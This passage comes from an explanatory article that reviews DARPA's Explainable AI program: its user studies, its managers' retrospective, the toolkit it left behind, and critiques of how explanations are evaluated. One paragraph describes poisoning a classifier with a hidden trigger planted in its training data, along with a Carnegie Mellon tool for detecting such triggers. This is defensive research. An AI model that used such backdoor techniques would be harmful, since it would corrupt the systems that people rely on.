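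Even then, some participants resisted. They had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II, whose built-in AI opponents behave predictably, and several called the helper terrible after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way. Participants commonly described the helper as if it were a person, for example by saying it was scared of big enemies. The team responded with a tutorial in which participants read explanations aloud and reflected on them, so the measured benefit comes from the explanations and the tutorial combined.

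### Radiologists and the limits of agreement

A Rutgers University study came closer to professional work. For *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) recruited seven radiology residents and a medical student to work with a neural network for detecting pneumothorax, or air trapped around a lung, in chest X-rays. In his slides, Turek describes the project as a collaboration with GE Healthcare.

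The system explained its diagnoses with examples from its training data, which it chose by a method called Bayesian Teaching:

P(D | Θ) ∝ P_L(Θ | D) × P(D)

Θ is the AI's diagnosis to explain, and D is a possible set of examples. P_L(Θ | D) is the probability that a learner who had seen only those examples would reach that diagnosis, and P(D) represents any prior preference for certain sets. The method favors examples that would lead the learner to the AI's diagnosis. In this study, the learner had the same architecture as the AI but trained only on the four examples in a set: one correct positive diagnosis, one correct negative, one false alarm and one miss. Participants also saw saliency maps.

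In the first part, participants diagnosed eight X-rays and then predicted the AI's diagnosis of each. They predicted six of the eight correctly on average, while guessing would average four. Turek's slides report that radiologists could predict the AI's diagnosis better than they could predict the condition itself. But they made their own diagnosis before seeing any explanation, and predicted the AI's after seeing a map of how likely it thought pneumothorax was at each point in the image. The AI computes its diagnosis from those probabilities, so the map showed them much of the answer.

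In the second part, participants saw the AI's diagnosis and decided whether to certify the AI for similar images. They certified it in 46 of the 64 trials where it was right and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. In the statistical model, the odds of certification were about five times as high when the AI was right (95% credible interval 2.2 to 10.7). Folke and colleagues interpreted this as appropriate trust.

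The study's design does not show that explanations produced the pattern of certification. Every participant saw saliency maps in every trial, so there was no group without explanations, and adding examples made no reliable difference. Certification depended mainly on whether participants agreed with the diagnosis. A competent radiologist who ignored the explanations and certified the diagnoses she agreed with would produce the same pattern. Participants' reasons are better evidence that the explanations had some use. In five cases they agreed with the diagnosis but withheld certification, and one of the most common reasons was that the AI had relied on the wrong part of the image.

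### Advice to a self-driving car

The takeaway about advisability comes from work at the University of California, Berkeley. *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020) presents a driving model that describes what it sees in words, turns the description into a command and steers accordingly. For example, it might turn "the road is wet" into "slow down". The model learns to make this conversion from human rules, so people can change how the car drives as well as read its reasons.

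Kim and colleagues first measured how closely such models matched a human driver's path over the next three seconds. When the models also received the car's speed, adding the rules to a comparable model cut the median error from 1.35 to 0.81 meters. Without the speed, the error fell only from 2.28 to 2.14 meters.

Kim and colleagues then moved the model to a driving simulator, where it sometimes failed to stop at stop markings, or at red lights in heavy rain. It failed less often when they gave it the advice "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign". Twenty judges rated their trust in the car from 1 to 5 after seeing its driving alone, its driving with explanations, or its driving and explanations before and after advice. Explanations raised trust slightly, and advice raised it further, by an amount they described as significant.

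Twenty people is a small sample for a headline finding of a program with 12,700 participants. The judges who saw the advice also saw the car correct a dangerous mistake, so they may have trusted it more simply because it drove better. To separate the effect of the advice from that of the better driving, researchers would need to show other judges the same improvement without any advice. It is also unclear whether more trust was warranted, because a car that stops at a red light only after someone tells it the light is red still needs an attentive driver.

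## The retrospective's verdict and the responses to it

The program's leaders assessed their own work in a short 2021 article for Applied AI Letters. Gunning had started the program, Turek had taken it over, Vorm had led the evaluation, and the remaining author, Wang, was a DARPA contractor. The article is a good record of what the people in charge came to believe, including where they changed their minds, but it has few figures that would let a reader check their judgments.

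They also said the "AI apocalypse" had become "a distant curiosity". Five years later, AI researchers were openly disputing how likely AI was to cause human extinction.

### What the managers concluded

Gunning and colleagues considered careful user studies essential for finding out whether an explanation works, and the program's results support this view. At Oregon State, the participants who wrote the best descriptions of the game agent sometimes made the worst predictions of its next move, which a developer would be unlikely to guess from looking at the display.

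The 2021 retrospective also concluded that teams combining computer scientists with psychologists had done best. This is plausible, but the program had dropped its plan for common test problems, so there was no shared score for ranking the teams. The psychologists agreed with the conclusion, and in *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems*, Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2022) recommended that every evaluation team include expert operators and specialists in psychological measurement.

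Gunning and colleagues concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone. They compared the problem to that of a doctor who must explain a diagnosis to a colleague, a patient or a review board. Turek's slides similarly distinguish between developers, who need fine detail to repair a system, end users, who need help with a decision, and regulators, who need to see that decisions meet their requirements.

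The psychologists doubted that people fit such categories. Hoffman, Klein and colleagues (2021), in *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems*, called the concept of a "stakeholder" misleading because the people they interviewed held several roles at once. Some interviewees also preferred playing with a system to having it explained. If so, one explanation for each type of user would not be enough.

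Fourth, the managers judged that measures of an explanation's effectiveness were still immature. They wanted measures that developers could apply easily, and more help from psychology in designing them. The program had paid for this kind of help, and the abandoned computational model shows how much work remained.

### Accuracy and explainability

The managers changed their minds most about accuracy. DARPA had assumed that the most accurate methods would be the hardest to explain, and drew a chart with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. By 2021, Gunning and colleagues thought that training a system to explain itself could make it more accurate. They reasoned that explanations give a system more to learn from, so it may represent the world better. They accepted that this might not always be true.

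Guided Zoom, a technique that Turek credited to the University of California, Berkeley, can correct an ordinary image classifier's wrong first answer. After the classifier makes its predictions, Guided Zoom uses an algorithm originally designed for explanation to find the evidence in the image behind them. It then compares that evidence with the evidence the classifier acquired in training.

| Images | Ordinary classifier | With Guided Zoom |
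|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

Guided Zoom removed about 15% of the errors on birds and 11% of those on dogs and aircraft. These gains are useful but don't quite support the managers' claim. Guided Zoom checks a classifier's evidence after it has made a prediction, which is different from training a system to explain itself, and nobody has to read or understand that evidence. Berkeley's driving model fits the claim better, since it learned to describe what it saw and steered more accurately when it also had human rules.

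The original assumption had little support either. Turek's slides label the chart "notional", meaning it was a sketch, not a plot of measurements. One system that is both accurate and explainable is enough to refute the idea that accuracy and explainability always conflict. To find out how often they conflict, researchers would need a measure of explainability, and the managers had just called such measures immature.

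Explanations can also help people find faults that automated checks miss. An attacker can poison a classifier by planting a hidden trigger in its training data, so that the classifier makes mistakes whenever the trigger appears. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that let people look for likely triggers and test them. Turek said, without giving figures, that a person using the tool did better than the automated systems of September 2020 did alone. The researchers also showed that an attacker doesn't need the exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model.

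### The toolkit

The program left behind a public collection of software and research called the Explainable AI Toolkit, or XAITK. One part is a searchable repository of the teams' separate contributions, including code, data and reports. The other is a common software framework for systems that classify data and systems that choose actions.

Developers kept working on at least some of the XAITK repository after the program ended. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which did not exist until 2022, supported xaitk-saliency, the package for heat maps, and an XAITK extension for JATIC, the office's project for testing AI systems. xaitk-saliency's *Release Notes* list 19 versions, up to 0.13.0. This does not show that anyone maintains the rest of the repository.

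Heat maps fared very well, which is a little awkward because they rank only one level above no support on the psychologists' scorecard. Their value depends on how people use them. One of the package's tutorials covers occlusion, a method that hides parts of an image in turn and records how the output changes. The analyst in the earlier truck example did much the same by hand, but she chose what to cover to test a particular suspicion.

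### What the psychologists thought was missing

Clancey (2019) made the broadest criticism while the program was still running, telling a conference panel that what makes a model explainable depends on what the person is doing, and that the program's first phase had not considered this. A user who must decide within seconds needs a different explanation from a planner who has weeks. Clancey said he did not mean to criticize the program, but he wanted the next phase to design explanation as part of a whole work system rather than as a separate module.

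He gave the example of the Boeing 737 Max 8, arguing that an explanation module would not have prevented its crashes, because the failures lay in how the manufacturer and the regulator designed and certified the automation and trained people to use it. The example shows that explanation leaves out a great deal, but it is less useful for deciding how to build a better explanation, which was the job DARPA had given its teams.

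In *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023), Hoffman, Miller and colleagues set out twelve principles for designing and testing explanations. They credited the program with giving the field a major push and spreading the distinction between local and global explanation. But they rejected the program's early model, in which a system delivers an explanation and the user benefits from it. This was partly self-criticism, since the psychologists had published that model in 2018.

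One of their principles is that people may not engage with explanations at all. They cited a 2022 experiment by Gajos and Mamykina on judgments about nutrition, in which some participants saw the AI's explanation but not its recommendation. These participants made better decisions and learned more than those who saw the recommendation, with or without an explanation. Presumably they had to think the problem through. The program's standard template would not have revealed this effect, because it varied the explanations but always showed the recommendation.

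Hoffman and colleagues also objected to convenient substitutes for real work, such as bird classification. Most studies assume one person doing one task with one program, while real workers use several systems at once and often have colleagues with conflicting goals. They acknowledged that some projects had addressed realistic problems, such as search-and-rescue drones and diagnosis from chest X-rays. Still, their criticism applies to much of the program's evidence, including the bird photographs on which Guided Zoom did best.

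### How much testing is enough

The managers and the psychologists both wanted more testing with users, but they had different kinds of test in mind. Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) argued in *"Minimum Necessary Rigor" in Empirically Evaluating Human–AI Work Systems* that testing has to be efficient as well as effective. A series of large experiments with complex designs takes too long for a prototype, and some of the rules of laboratory research don't suit prototype testing.

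The same researchers gave the practical reason in their 2022 recommendations. At a meeting about buying a new technology, a senior official said that the military had lost enthusiasm for experiments that cost too much, took too long and produced obsolete data. Hoffman and colleagues recommended small studies that test one or a few hypotheses and include experienced operators. They wrote that if a new tool brings no clear gain with ten people, something is very wrong with its design.

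That rule would reject many helpful tools. Suppose ten people work both with and without an explanation, and their average gain is half the standard deviation of their individual gains. The result would pass the usual significance test only about 29% of the time. Hoffman and colleagues would probably reply that such a gain is too small to matter. They treated significance tests as exploratory and wanted marked improvements. They also reported that one interviewee would not welcome a tool unless it let users succeed at 85% of key tasks on first use.

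A 1993 study of the AWACS, a radar aircraft, was offered as a model. In it, Klinger and colleagues found 40 problems with the operators' workstation and redesigned it. Eighteen operators had only about five hours with the new version, after hundreds of hours with the old one, yet their performance was notably better than that in archived records of earlier work.

This is persuasive evidence for the new workstation. A similar study of an explainable system would not show that its explanations had helped, because it would lack a group using the same system with the explanations turned off. The psychologists were stricter than the program about participants and their tasks, but less strict about experimental controls. Their approach is more useful to a buyer who wants to know whether a tool works than to a researcher who wants to know why it works.

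### What the field did next

Most researchers did not follow the call for user studies, though how many did not is uncertain. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues, all at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested testing on people. The researchers read these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 included an evaluation of their methods with people, which is 54% of the relevant papers they read and 0.7% of the original total.

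The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. To count as possible user research, a paper needed a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The search terms did not include "study", so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" would not have matched. Suh and colleagues did not check a sample of the roughly 18,000 papers that the search excluded. They argued that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%, but the error could be larger. In an article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Suh said the team had expected 30% or 40%.

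Smaller surveys that Suh and colleagues cited are probably a better guide. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five evaluated its method with users. Wells and Bednarz found user testing in 8 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning. By these counts, most papers still lack the user testing that the managers called essential, but the share that include it is well above 1%.

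The tests themselves also had problems. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many relied on students, and some had only two or three experts. Some researchers asked participants little more than whether an explanation was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse one. Suh and colleagues found that researchers who ran no human test often assumed an explanation must be clear if it was short or in ordinary language. That assumption is riskier now that language models can write a fluent explanation of almost anything, because fluent text can still confuse a reader or misdescribe the system.

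Research on how explanations are displayed has a similar gap. In *Explanation User Interfaces*, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) wrote that developers often treat presentation as secondary and that user-centered design remains relatively underexplored. Clancey had said much the same six years earlier.

Researchers were also still arguing about what to measure. Stumpf, Teso and Daly organized a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science center, where participants discussed standardized metrics and reusable experimental designs. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), a paper on AI tools for doctors, criticized research on human-computer interaction, including its authors' own, for focusing on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance. These measures suit cases where a doctor accepts or rejects a yes-or-no diagnosis, as in the program's X-ray study, but much clinical work doesn't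 take that form.

Even appropriate reliance is hard to measure. Jessica Hullman, who studies how people use data and models, pointed out in a 2023 blog post that researchers often define appropriate reliance as agreeing with the AI when the AI is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Suppose a user knows only that a system is right 90% of the time and that she is right 70% of the time. She should follow the system. It will be wrong one time in ten, and many researchers would then say she relied on it too much, though her decision was sensible.

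### Explaining the most complex models

Ulrike von Luxburg, a machine learning theorist, argued that explanations work least well where people need them most, a more basic objection that better measures would not remove. Hullman described her talk in the same post. Von Luxburg first set aside cases in which the explainer has something to hide, such as a company that refuses a loan and can choose among methods that give different explanations of the same decision. DARPA's analysts and operators were in a better position, since they and their developers both wanted accurate explanations.

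Even then, accuracy and simplicity conflict. A popular method called SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the system's inputs, based on the average difference each one makes. Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one of two sensors is on, and all four combinations are equally likely. When the first sensor is on and the second is off, SHAP gives each a credit of 0.25. A user who saw only those two numbers would not learn that the alarm sounds only when one sensor is on and the other is off.

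The remedy is to add terms for combinations of inputs:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Here f(x) is the system's output, f₀ is a constant, the next terms each depend on one input, and the terms after those each depend on a pair. For the alarm, each sensor alone now gets 0 and the pair gets 0.5, which correctly locates the cause. Von Luxburg presented the result that such an explanation can represent the system faithfully if it includes combinations as large as any the system uses. But 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three, and about 10³⁰ groups in all. A deep network may have many more inputs, so its complete explanation would be unreadable, and a short one would average over most of what matters.

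Hullman considered a pragmatic reply. If people must make the final decision anyway, and explanations help them decide better, then the explanations have some value however little they reveal. She doubted that anyone should build a research program on such a weak justification.

The DARPA studies suggest a better reply, which is that users seldom need to know the whole function. The analyst using the truck classifier only needed to know that it missed trucks in fields. Oregon State's reviewers found real flaws in an agent even though they could not have described the agent completely, and the StarCraft players learned when their helper would fail.

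The reply depends on the failures having a pattern that a person can learn. The failures planted in the StarCraft helper had such a pattern, but the Amidar agent's failures did not. A user cannot tell in advance whether a new deep network's failures will have one.
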